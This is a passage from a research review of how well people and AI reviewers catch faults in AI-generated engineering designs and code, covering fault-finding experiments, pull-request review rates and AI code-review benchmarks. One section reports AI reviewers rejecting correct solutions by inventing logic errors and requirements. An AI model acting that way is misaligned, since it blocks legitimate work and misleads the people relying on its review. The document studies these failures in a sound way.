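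After each session, the professionals estimated what share of the faults they had found. Across the three methods, they estimated 75% on average but had found 50%. The readers' estimates followed their results most closely, but a reviewer's feeling of having found nearly everything is still weak evidence that they have.

Later experiments were less favourable to reading. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading* (Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar experiment run eight times in Spain and Uruguay. Six of the runs included code reading, with about 350 students in total. Both testing methods did better than reading, and the readers' success varied significantly between programs.

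The scoring favored the testers, however. Juristo and colleagues gave a tester credit for any test that would make a fault visible, whereas a reader had to report the fault. This is generous to human testers, who overlooked about 30% of the faults visible in their own test results in Basili and Selby's experiment. The scoring is a fairer guide to automated testing, since a program that compares every result with the right answer doesn't overlook visible faults.

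Differences between the participants may also explain part of the disagreement, since only the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment did better by reading. Infrastructure reviewers are professionals too, so that group is the closer match, at least for controller programs.

### The faults that testing leaves behind

Readers can be useful even if they find fewer faults than testers, as long as they find different ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller, 1997) compared the same three methods with 47 students. The methods were about equally effective individually and much more effective in combination.

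Basili and Selby's results suggest that reading is better for finding interface faults and functional testing is better for finding control faults. Interface faults arise when one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about something outside it. Readers found about 47% of them, functional testers 31% and structural testers 25%. Control faults send the program down the wrong path. Functional testers found the most of these, with 67% compared with 43% for readers. The steel-mill stall had features of both kinds of fault, because a faulty condition sent the controller to the wrong rule and the consequences depended on how the mill treated small cuts.

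The most useful data for infrastructure come from an experiment on railway signalling that Littlewood and colleagues analysed. The experimenters trained students to check signalling code either by reading it or by testing it, then gave them two simulated programs, each containing eight faults of kinds found at real signalling contractors. The analysis covered 27 readers and 36 testers. The table shows the share of faults that different combinations of readers and testers would miss.

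| Who checks the program | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| One tester | 48% |
| One reader | 43% |
| Two testers | 31% |
| Two readers | 24% |
| One reader and one tester | 19% |

One tester misses 48.3% of the faults, and a tester and a reader together miss 18.9%. The reader therefore finds an estimated 61% of the faults that the tester missed (1 − 18.9 / 48.3).

A reader may be just as useful after more testing. The same data imply that if five testers worked independently, a reader would find about 71% of the faults that all five missed. Several of the faults that were hardest for testers to find were fairly easy for readers. One was missed by 94% of testers but only 15% of readers.

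Readers missed 70% of the faults in code that used labels for parts of a train's route, while testers missed 29%. Engineers create these labels by applying a rule to information from the track plan, and they often make mistakes. A reader who has to apply the same confusing rule as the designer may well make the same mistake.

A catch rate of 61% is above the 36% in the worked example, but reviewers of a real design would probably catch a smaller share of the faults. The experimenters chose faults that people could find by either method. The testers were students, whereas a company may run thousands of automated simulations, which would leave different faults. The readers also had eight faults to find in each program, and people tend to search less well when faults are rare.

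### Readable rules and transparent models

Engineers may also have to review the rules that a design must obey. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can tell if such rules are adequate. The three researchers work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and their experiment used signal temporal logic, a notation for stating how quantities must behave over time. For example,

G<sub>[0,20]</sub>(*d* > 0)

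means that the distance *d* must stay above zero at every moment from 0 to 20. With F in place of G, *d* would only have to be above zero at some moment in that period.

The 62 participants looked at a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who stood still. Participants saw a starting position and a set of rules, and had to choose one of three answers:

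- The rules are valid, because every plan that obeys them wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
- The rules allow a plan that loses.

Suppose the rules require blue to avoid every red player and reach the flag within 20 steps. Many plans that obey these rules would win, but blue could also obey them by reaching the flag and staying there, because nothing requires a return home. The third answer is therefore correct. Similarly, the rules in the steel-mill audit prohibited dangerous cuts but didn't require the slab to be finished.

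After an explanation of the notation and some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned extra money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, since half of the 60 cases were valid.

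Participants were right more often than wrong about valid rules, but the reverse was true for rules that allowed blue to lose. For a safety reviewer, the second kind of mistake is the dangerous one. Siu and colleagues suspect that some participants stopped once they found one winning plan, when they needed to consider every plan the rules allowed.

Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and proving what a system does, scored somewhat higher. But they were very confident in general, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers.

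Neither translating the formulas into plain English nor presenting them as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy. Many participants preferred the English version, so preference was a poor guide to which format would help. Participants seemed to have more trouble working out what the rules permit than reading the symbols.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described this kind of logic as interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

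The 45% figure is a poor estimate of how well an engineer would check a controller program. Only 13 of the 62 participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, and all of them were new to the task. They also had to check logical formulas, which leave the reader to imagine every plan that satisfies them. Control code usually specifies one action for each situation, which is probably easier to follow. The experiment is more relevant to engineers who must approve a specification, particularly if an AI system wrote it.

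A transparent model can be easier to understand without helping people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports randomised experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone saw predictions from models that behaved identically, but only some people could see how the model worked. The models also used either few or many pieces of information.

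Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But transparency did not make people better at following the model when doing so would have helped. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see how it worked were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers think the extra detail overloaded them.

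This is a problem for the argument for readable designs, because a reader who can work out what a design will do may still miss that it is wrong. However, the participants were deciding how far to trust individual predictions, while a design reviewer looks for faults in the model itself, has more time and can compare it with a specification. The experiments are a reason to measure how many faults reviewers catch, rather than assume that transparency helps them catch more.

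### Checks on engineering designs

Structural engineers have also studied design checking, on a smaller scale. In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) examined three kinds of check: engineers checking their own work, independent detailed checks, and overview checks, in which an engineer looks over a design without redoing the calculations. For self-checking, they used data from students who reassessed their own exam answers. For the other two, they surveyed practising engineers. They modelled mathematically how the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience affect the result, but they had limited data to compare the models with and considered their findings preliminary.

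In another survey, *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking*, practising engineers checked wind-load calculations for a low-rise frame that contained several planted errors. The survey compared their success in finding each error with its size, its effect on the design and the time they spent. Existing models of checking were too simple to match the results.

*Error control in member design* simulated the design of a sloping roof beam in a steel-framed building, because nobody can run experiments with errors in real buildings. In the simulation, checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved reliability the most, and two separate checks were often enough to eliminate nearly all failures caused by human error.

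A second check helps less when both checkers tend to miss the same faults. If each independently catches 60% of the faults, together they miss 16%. In the railway experiment, two readers would have missed 18% if their misses had been independent, but the estimate from the data is 24%, because some faults were hard for most readers to find. A firm that wants a second check may therefore gain more from one that uses a different method.

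Engineers can also find mistakes by running a model and checking whether the results make sense. *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models* (Savoie and Frey, 2012) tested this with 54 engineers and other technical staff at Draper Laboratory, whose median experience was 12 years. They adjusted seven settings in a simulation of a small catapult to land a ball as close as possible to a target. Savoie and Frey had swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms, but told the participants only to treat the simulation as if a colleague had sent it.

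Half the participants changed one setting at a time. The other half followed a standard experimental plan in which any two runs differed in four settings. Afterwards, Savoie and Frey asked whether the results had seemed reasonable. In the group that changed one setting at a time, 14 of the 27 people identified the problem with the arm, compared with 1 of 27 in the other group.

Knowledge of the physics helped, but the method mattered more. Savoie and Frey estimated that a participant using the standard plan would have needed a knowledge score more than two standard deviations above average to offset the plan's disadvantage. An engineer who changes only the arm can predict whether the ball should go further. With four changes at once, some may increase the distance and others reduce it, so almost any result can look plausible.

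The participants saw the simulation's results but not its code, so the study did not test reading. A reviewer can still use the same approach with an AI-generated design, by changing one input at a time and predicting the effect before running the simulation. Comparing the design with a familiar one that differs in only one way should help for the same reason.

Even a skilled reviewer is unlikely to find a fault in a part of the design that the review leaves out. The review of the Florida bridge covered the structure as a whole but not its connections, where the fault was.

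An analysis of the whole structure gives the forces that reach each connection, but engineers need a further calculation to find out whether the connection can carry them. The analysis also dealt with the completed bridge, whereas the bridge fell during construction. Anyone relying on the firm's certificate would have needed to know which calculations the reviewer had repeated.

### Conditions that raise the catch rate

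Readers have the best chance of finding faults in short artefacts. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment found about 75% of the faults in a program of 147 lines, averaged over the three methods, but only 28% in one of 365 lines. The programs differed in other ways too, so length may not explain the whole gap. The 365-line program was the longest in the experiment, and Juristo and colleagues used none longer than 209 lines, so neither experiment justifies assuming a high catch rate for a program of several thousand lines.

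Fagan's figures suggest how long a thorough review of a longer program would take. For complex systems software, he recommended that each inspector prepare at about 125 lines an hour and that the team then meet to review about 150 lines an hour. Because inspectors find fewer errors after two hours, he limited meetings to two hours each, with at most two a day. At those rates, a team of four would need more than eight days of meetings to review a 5,000-line controller, and nearly 300 staff hours, including preparation. The Aetna team worked about four times as fast on a business program.

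Expertise helps only somewhat. In Basili and Selby's experiment, the most experienced professionals, who averaged 15 years in the job, found 5.0 faults per program, compared with 3.9 for the most junior. In *Decision model for overview checking of engineering designs*, engineers judged from a quick look whether a structure was undersized, correct or oversized. Experience made no difference to whether they correctly judged a design to be safe, but it seemed to help them choose economical designs.

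The kind of expertise also matters. Siu and colleagues cite earlier research on computer scientists trained in Z, another formal notation. Short courses helped them read the notation but not interpret it correctly, and years of experience with formal methods were the best predictor of accuracy. Someone reviewing a controller probably needs experience with both the programming language and the plant.

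The evidence for checklists is thinner. Before each meeting, Fagan's inspectors studied lists of common errors, which included questions such as whether the program checks every default value. Fagan did not compare them with inspectors who had no list, so the 82% at Aetna doesn't show how much the lists contributed. But a checklist takes little effort to use, and it can supply facts that aren't in the artefact. A question about what the mill does with a cut below 1 mm would have given a reader of the steel-mill controller the missing information.

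The case for giving reviewers a definite question is stronger, although none of these experiments tested it directly. The capture-the-flag participants had to say whether a set of rules was valid, and they tended to say yes. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to pick out the valid specification from several, or showing them examples of behaviour that a specification allows. A firm could also ask the reviewer to look for a failure. For example, an engineer who is asked whether a boiler controller is safe can approve it after following a few normal starts, but has to look at the unusual cases if asked to find a sequence of sensor readings that would keep the burner on above the pressure limit.

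## How reviewers treat AI-generated designs

In most of the experiments on fault-finding, people checked work that other people had done. Reviewers may behave differently when they know a design came from an AI system. Some may distrust it and check it more closely, while others may assume it is correct. A reviewer who receives three times as many designs as before may read few of them properly, whatever they think of AI.

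### Choosing between AI-generated drones

In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) tested how people choose between AI-generated designs. All 156 participants were students, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 taking an engineering design course.

Participants had to pick the best drone for each of three jobs, such as watching wildfires for a fire department. One job offered 2 drones, another 8 and another 16. For each job, participants saw the drones in three formats: performance figures, 3D pictures, and both together. The table shows how often they picked the best one.

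| Drones to choose from | Figures only | Figures and picture | Picture only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.9% | 63.8% | 10.6% | 50% |
| 8 | 47.5% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 41.3% | 24.4% | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Participants did best with the numbers alone, and adding the picture lowered their success in all three jobs. With only the picture, they did worse than random guessing, because the best drone in each set had an unusual shape and most people preferred a conventional one. The percentages correspond to 160 responses, four more than the reported number of participants, but the differences in success are far too large for that to matter.

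Xu and colleagues measured the size of these differences with Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference divided by how much it varied from person to person. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For figures alone versus figures with a picture, *d* among the engineering students was 0.63 with 2 drones and 0.30 with 8 or 16. Among the hobbyists it was 0.71 with 2 drones, 0.52 with 8 and 0.37 with 16, though the last was not statistically significant. For figures alone versus pictures alone, *d* ranged from 0.71 to 2.31.

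In one task, people chose between two drones. One cost $657 and could hover for 429 seconds and lift 50 kg. The other cost $845 and could hover for 212 seconds and lift 27 kg. Shown only these figures, 155 people chose the better drone. When they could also see that its propellers were on a different level from its body, 55 of them switched to the worse one, which looked like an ordinary drone.

The scoring favoured participants who looked only at the figures, so this result may not be evidence against showing engineers the design itself. Xu and colleagues defined the best drone with a formula that gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, cost and the load the drone can carry, which is its maximum lift minus its own mass. Participants could read or calculate all four from the table, so the picture could not help them find the answer. Xu and colleagues also warned participants that a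 design might not work in real life, and asked them to consider factors that the AI had not simulated. Someone who rejected a lopsided drone because it would be hard to repair was following these instructions, but the scoring counted that choice as a mistake.

The experiment tested how well people choose the highest-performing drone, which is a different skill from finding a dangerous fault. The researchers did not hide a fault in any of the drones. If a drone's propellers would hit its own frame but the simulator ignored collisions, the performance figures would look excellent and only the picture could reveal the problem.

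The preference for conventional shapes is still a concern, because reviewers who treat familiarity as a sign of quality may check conventional designs too lightly. Xu and colleagues suggest that people should look at the numbers before the pictures and compare only a few designs at a time. A reviewer who dislikes an odd shape could also write down how they expect it to fail, which would give the design team something to test.

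### Engineers who work with AI

Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Context*, interviewed 17 employees of a large chip manufacturer, including heavy users of its in-house AI tools. These engineers had trouble getting a general-purpose tool to take account of the particular problem and the conventions of their company and team. This troubled them more than inaccurate output, because their work already included checks to catch mistakes.

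That is reassuring only where the existing checks are good. Chip companies simulate a design extensively before manufacturing it, but a small engineering firm may have one person check a foundation calculation. The interviews also cover only what engineers said about errors, so they don't show how many errors the engineers missed. Anyone who had given up on the tools because the tools made mistakes would not have counted as a heavy user.

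AI-generated documents can also look more reliable than they are. In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) had language models write parts of a systems-engineering document that sets out what a complex system must do, and compared them with an expert's version. When the researchers wrote careful prompts, text-comparison software could not distinguish the AI versions from the expert's. But a close reading revealed that the models had fixed requirements too early, made unsupported numerical estimates, and tended to specify too much.

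A reviewer can't tell an unsupported number from a supported one without asking where it came from. However, the study found that software failed to tell the documents apart, which doesn't show that an engineer would have missed these problems. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

*Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (Gass, 2026) describes a case in which a person corrected an AI tool's proposals for wiring a two-zone home heat pump. For the larger zone, the manufacturer required a circuit that could carry at least 22 amps, with a breaker of no more than 30 amps. The tool suggested 12-gauge copper wire, a 25-amp breaker and a type of cable unsuitable for the outdoor part of the circuit. It sometimes also suggested a single-pole breaker, although the 240-volt circuit needed a two-pole one.

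The designer asked the tool to justify its choices against the US National Electrical Code and told it about conditions its first answer had left out, such as the outdoor wiring. The tool then changed its answer to thicker, 10-gauge wire suitable for wet locations, a 30-amp breaker and two-pole protection. It made these changes only when the designer raised the relevant rule or condition, so a designer who didn't know the code might well have accepted the first answer.

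The case covers a single installation, Gass reconstructed the conversation afterwards, and nobody counted the faults the designer missed. Some changes also went beyond what safety required. Gass considers the thinner wire technically adequate in the smaller zone, but the designer used the thicker wire in both zones for consistency.

Organisations that run power grids, railways and air traffic are planning AI assistants for their staff. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) worked with operators including the French grid company RTE, Swiss Federal Railways and NAV Portugal. Their paper, *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, describes how an assistant might suggest ways to relieve an overloaded power line or reschedule delayed trains. The paper proposes these uses but does not test them. They also involve supervising running networks, so even good results from control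 rooms would be weak evidence about design review.

None of this work measures the share of dangerous faults that licensed engineers catch in AI-generated infrastructure designs. To apply the break-even rule, a firm has to either estimate that share from experiments on other kinds of work, such as the railway-signalling code, or measure it by planting faults in its own designs.

### How often people review AI-written code

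Software projects have records of many thousands of real decisions about AI-written work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that in mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written pull requests that projects merged, or accepted into their code, had no recorded human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%.

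Independent checking had not necessarily caught up, though. Often the only person who examines an AI-written change is the one who asked the AI to write it. This was true of 40.1% of AI-written pull requests, while the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that AI code gets more independent review than human code if that person counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as the author. An engineering firm would normally count them as the author and ask somebody else to check the work.

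The choice of projects can also reverse the comparison between AI-written and human-written code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 AI-written pull requests had no review of any kind. But in projects that had both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones had no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

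AI tools did much of that reviewing. In the projects with both kinds of pull request, humans reviewed 30% of the AI-written ones and 31% of the human-written ones. Human reviewers commented less on the AI-written code, leaving about 43 review comments per 100 AI-written pull requests, compared with 74 per 100 human-written ones. About a quarter of the human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a failed test.

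Review also depends on who submits the code. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests from people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. When an AI agent submitted the code by itself, only 1.3% of pull requests closed without a comment or review. Perhaps colleagues assume that people check the AI's work before putting their names to it. Engineers who use AI for a calculation will usually submit it under their own names too, so checkers may review it no more closely than other work, even if the engineer has barely read it.

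A few prolific contributors can account for much of the difference in review rates between AI-written and human-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI research and development projects, the share of merged pull requests formally reviewed by another person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written code. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor. Among the contributors who submitted the most pull requests, the review rate fell below 30%.

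### When AI writes faster than people can review

The best evidence on workload comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 of the company's pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of new pull requests. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

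During the study, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout, people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

Reviewers did not review AI-written code less closely than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the company set its goal, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. The volume of code therefore seems to explain the decline in human review better than a habit of trusting AI does.

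The company saw no obvious fall in quality, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses defects and incidents, and that the growing number of pull requests also dilutes it. It would be even less informative for infrastructure, where a fault can stay hidden for decades.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 comment threads in 300 public projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. A study by He and colleagues, however, found no increase in the number of review rounds.

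Both results could be right, since a reviewer can ask more questions about a change without asking for another revision. The threads are also an incomplete record. People reviewed AI-written code in only 6,519 of them, and the data don't include pull requests that nobody commented on.

### The depth of a review

These records show that somebody approved a change or wrote a comment, but not how carefully they read it. A reviewer who approved a change without comment may have studied it for an hour or not at all. Colleagues may also discuss a change in a meeting, or test it on their own computers, without leaving any record. The person who prompted the AI may have read every line before submitting the code.

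Comments are not a reliable sign of a thorough review either. Duma and colleagues counted "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as human review comments, along with detailed criticism of the design. They tried to separate such short remarks from real evaluation but found no stable dividing line.

A firm has to test its reviewers to find out how well they understand AI-generated designs. Besides planting faults, it could ask a reviewer to predict what a design will do in a case that nobody has simulated yet. For example, someone who has approved a boiler controller might have to say when the burner will shut off if a temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C. The firm could then run the simulation and compare the result with the prediction.

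### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the same output would get from a person. It may explain why reviewers approve designs without comments, but a tired reviewer with a long queue would do the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give reviewers identical designs with planted faults, and tell half the reviewers that an engineer made the designs and the other half that an AI did.

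None of the studies described here ran that experiment. METR's maintainers, for instance, did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The closest laboratory evidence is the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, in which students found fewer defects when they believed a robot had already checked the boards. But the comparison group worked with no earlier check at all, so the students may have relaxed because the boards had already been checked, not because a robot had checked them.

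Yu and others, cited by Agarwal and colleagues, found that in real projects individual reviewers approved more AI-written changes and commented less over time. This could be automation bias, or it could be reasonable if the reviewers had learned which kinds of change their AI tools handle well.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners, most of whom said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. With AI-written pull requests, they also pay more attention to the size of the change and the expertise of the person who prompted the AI. But they reported largely similar kinds of checks for AI-written and human-written pull requests.

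Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, also surveyed 239 practitioners. Few rejected AI-written code just because of its origin. Respondents were more willing to spend time on a change if it was limited in scope and an identifiable person could explain it, had tested it beyond the automatic checks and would take responsibility for it later. Both surveys record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do when many pull requests are waiting.

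Overload is a better-supported explanation than automation bias for the decline in human review of AI code. Limiting each reviewer's workload would help with overload, but hiding the author's identity may do more to reduce automation bias.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Many companies expect an engineer and an AI system to make better decisions together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea with a meta-analysis, combining the results of more than 100 experimental studies, most of them on older kinds of AI that don't generate text or images.

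Whether AI advice appears to improve a review depends on whether the advised engineer is compared with an engineer working alone or with the AI alone. Suppose an engineer working alone judges 70% of designs correctly, an AI system judges 85% correctly, and the engineer with the AI's advice judges 80% correctly. The advice has helped the engineer, but the AI alone would have judged more designs correctly.

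Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

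Performance was better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Improvements over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that these associations may not be causal, and that the experiments varied so much that the averages may not apply to any particular use. The AI agents that collected the data may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

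If the 2024 pattern continues, adding a person to a decision will lower average performance more often as AI improves. This is a less serious objection to human review when the reviewer and the AI don't have to agree on one answer. A design review can work as a separate check, in which either the reviewer or the automated test can stop a design. As long as a pass from one doesn't cancel the other's objection or make anyone less careful, the two checks together catch at least as many faults as the better one alone. In the railway experiment, a reader and a tester together missed less than half as many faults as either did alone.

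The drawback is that sound designs now have two chances of being rejected. But an AI system that judges 99% of designs correctly could still approve one that floods a town, so average performance is a poor guide to safety.

### Steering a search before it ends

In an automated search, engineers usually see a design only after the system has selected it. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets experts intervene while a language model is still writing and revising programs. The tool displays the programs as a family tree, summarises the idea behind each one and shows how any two differ. An AI assistant explains the code line by line. Experts can suggest a change in plain language, merge two programs, or ban a program so that the search stops building on it.

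One of the researchers used the tool for a week on an optimisation problem. He noticed that the program he was inspecting never ran for more than 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. Without writing any code, he told the search to use the remaining time, which raised the score from about 44,000 to 44,500, and then merged the program with another, which raised it to about 45,000.

Twelve people, most of them graduate students, compared EvoMaestro with an existing interface. They rated how well each one helped them understand the search on a seven-point scale, and EvoMaestro averaged 6.2, compared with 4.7 for the existing interface. They also reported less mental effort and frustration with EvoMaestro. Liang and colleagues did not test whether steering led to better final programs. The ratings also don't show that participants understood the programs correctly, and the researchers warn that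 the AI's explanations can be plausible but wrong.

Steering could help in infrastructure because an engineer can correct a bad idea before the search builds on it. If an early boiler controller moves its fuel valve thousands of times a day, the engineer can ban that design and add a penalty for valve wear to the evaluator. But engineers who share the drone participants' taste for conventional designs might ban unusual ones that would have worked well.

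An engineer who steers a search becomes one of the designers. They may know the resulting design better than anyone, but they chose some of its ideas and may miss the same flaws the search missed. Under the usual sequence of do, check, approve, a different engineer should check the design.

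## What proofs and AI reviewers can take over

A machine could also do the separate check on an AI-generated design. The best AI reviewer in a recent test took about ten minutes and $3 per software change, with a median change of 189 lines. A team of four working at the rates Fagan recommended would spend about 11 staff hours on a change of that size. The machine doesn't get tired or approve changes unread because its queue is too long. Formal verification tools go further and prove that a program obeys a rule for every possible input. If machines also find more faults than people do, a firm that insists on human review is paying more for a worse check.

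### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,800 code review tasks published in October 2026. A lights-off factory runs with nobody inside, and in software the term means that AI both writes and reviews the code.

Of the 1,800 tasks, 1,000 come from 98 open-source projects. In half of these tasks, a human reviewer had found the bug before the project merged the change. In the other half, the bug got past review and somebody reported it later, so the researchers traced the fix back to the change that introduced the bug. The other 800 tasks come from two private code bases at a large company, which the AI models can't have seen in training.

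The agent receives the project as it stood at the time, along with the proposed change and its description, but is not told that the change contains a bug. It lists its findings, most severe first, and three other AI models decide by majority vote whether any of the top five matches the known bug. In a sample of 40 reviews, their decisions agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own.

The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source tasks. Five months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had let through.

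The 64.2% is the more relevant figure for the break-even rule, because human reviewers had missed those bugs, and presumably the projects' tests had too. It is far above the 36% needed in the worked example, although bugs in public software may be very different from dangerous faults in a plant. It also supports making designs readable, because an AI reviewer needs something to read too and would probably learn little more than a person from the weights of a neural policy. A good AI reviewer therefore raises *r*, the extra catch rate from being able to read the design, and adds almost nothing to the cost of review.

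On the private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know other parts of the project or run the program. Yang and colleagues estimate that this difference in visibility explains a fifth of the performance gap. An infrastructure controller is probably more like the private code, since much of what its reviewer needs to know is about the plant.

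CRBugBench contains only bugs that people eventually found, so it can't show how well agents would find faults nobody has noticed yet, which may be the most important ones in infrastructure. The benchmark also measures recall, the share of known bugs that an agent finds, but not false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and its score would be the same whether the findings that didn't match a known bug were real problems or nonsense.

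### Correct code that AI reviewers reject

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured false alarms. They asked five language models whether solutions to more than 700 small programming tasks met the written requirements. Each task had a correct and a faulty solution, and the models could not run the code.

On one set of 164 tasks, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it rejected 59%, and when it had to propose a fix as well, it rejected 73%. The share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer instructions had mostly made it stricter. Other models changed less. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rejection rate for correct solutions, for example, went from 26% to 34%.

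Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these wrong rejections. Of these, 48% cited a logic error that did not exist, and 14% cited an invented requirement. The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rejected 36% of the correct solutions in the same set when given the longest instructions. Current models may do much better.

In the worked example, a reviewer that strict would not be worth using at a cost of €1 million per wrongly rejected design. But false alarms cost little if an engineer can dismiss them quickly.

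Jin and Chen propose automating some of that work with a filter that runs tests on both the original code and the code with the model's suggested fix, to see whether the fix was needed. But a design review is supposed to find the faults that tests can't detect, and the filter may throw out correct objections to those faults.

### People who start from an AI's review

Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. The benchmark was designed so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, and the agent caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The calculation assumes that people would still catch as many bugs if they could see an AI's review.

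Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, give reason to doubt that. They planted 48 problems in 12 short programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, all but one of them working professionals. For each review, the developer had either no help, a review by GPT-4, or a supposedly automatic review that identified every planted problem.

Developers with no help found a median of 50% of the planted problems. Those given GPT-4's review also found 50%, even though the review contained 42% of them on average. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised and reported more problems in total, 11.8 per review compared with 7.7. But the additional problems were mostly minor, and two outside developers rated the planted ones as more serious. The AI review didn't save time, and neither did a perfect review, because developers still had to check each comment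 against the code.

The developers who started from GPT-4's review concentrated on the places it mentioned. Together, they commented on 371 different lines, while the unaided developers commented on 484.

Current AI reviewers are far better than GPT-4, so the combined total would now be higher. Developers who received the perfect review usually reported everything in it. But a firm keeps a person alongside a good AI reviewer to catch what the AI misses, and a person who looks mainly where the AI has flagged problems can easily miss the same things. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own. The study is weaker evidence about dangerous faults, because most of the planted problems were in the code's structure or documentation.

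More detailed explanations can increase people's trust in an AI reviewer without making them agree with it more often. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) had 34 participants accept or reject real code changes with three versions of an AI reviewer. The first gave only a recommendation, the second added comments, and the third also highlighted and explained the relevant code. Participants trusted the third version most, rating it 3.99 out of 5, but agreed most often with the second, following 89% of its recommendations. The researchers suggest that the fuller explanations may have led people to question the AI more. The trust and agreement results don't show whether participants noticed when the AI was wrong.

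Companies have had mixed experiences with AI code review. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), nine expert developers used an AI reviewer for 15 days, and four said it saved them time. Others complained of wrong or irrelevant comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, generally preferred AI-led reviews, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

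### Proving that a controller obeys a rule

An AI reviewer may overlook a fault that a formal check would be certain to find. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, describe a suitable example from a coking refinery. A controller has to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow transmitter has failed. If both happen, the failure takes priority. Agents4PLC, an AI system that writes and formally checks programs for industrial controllers, produced a program that worked roughly like this:

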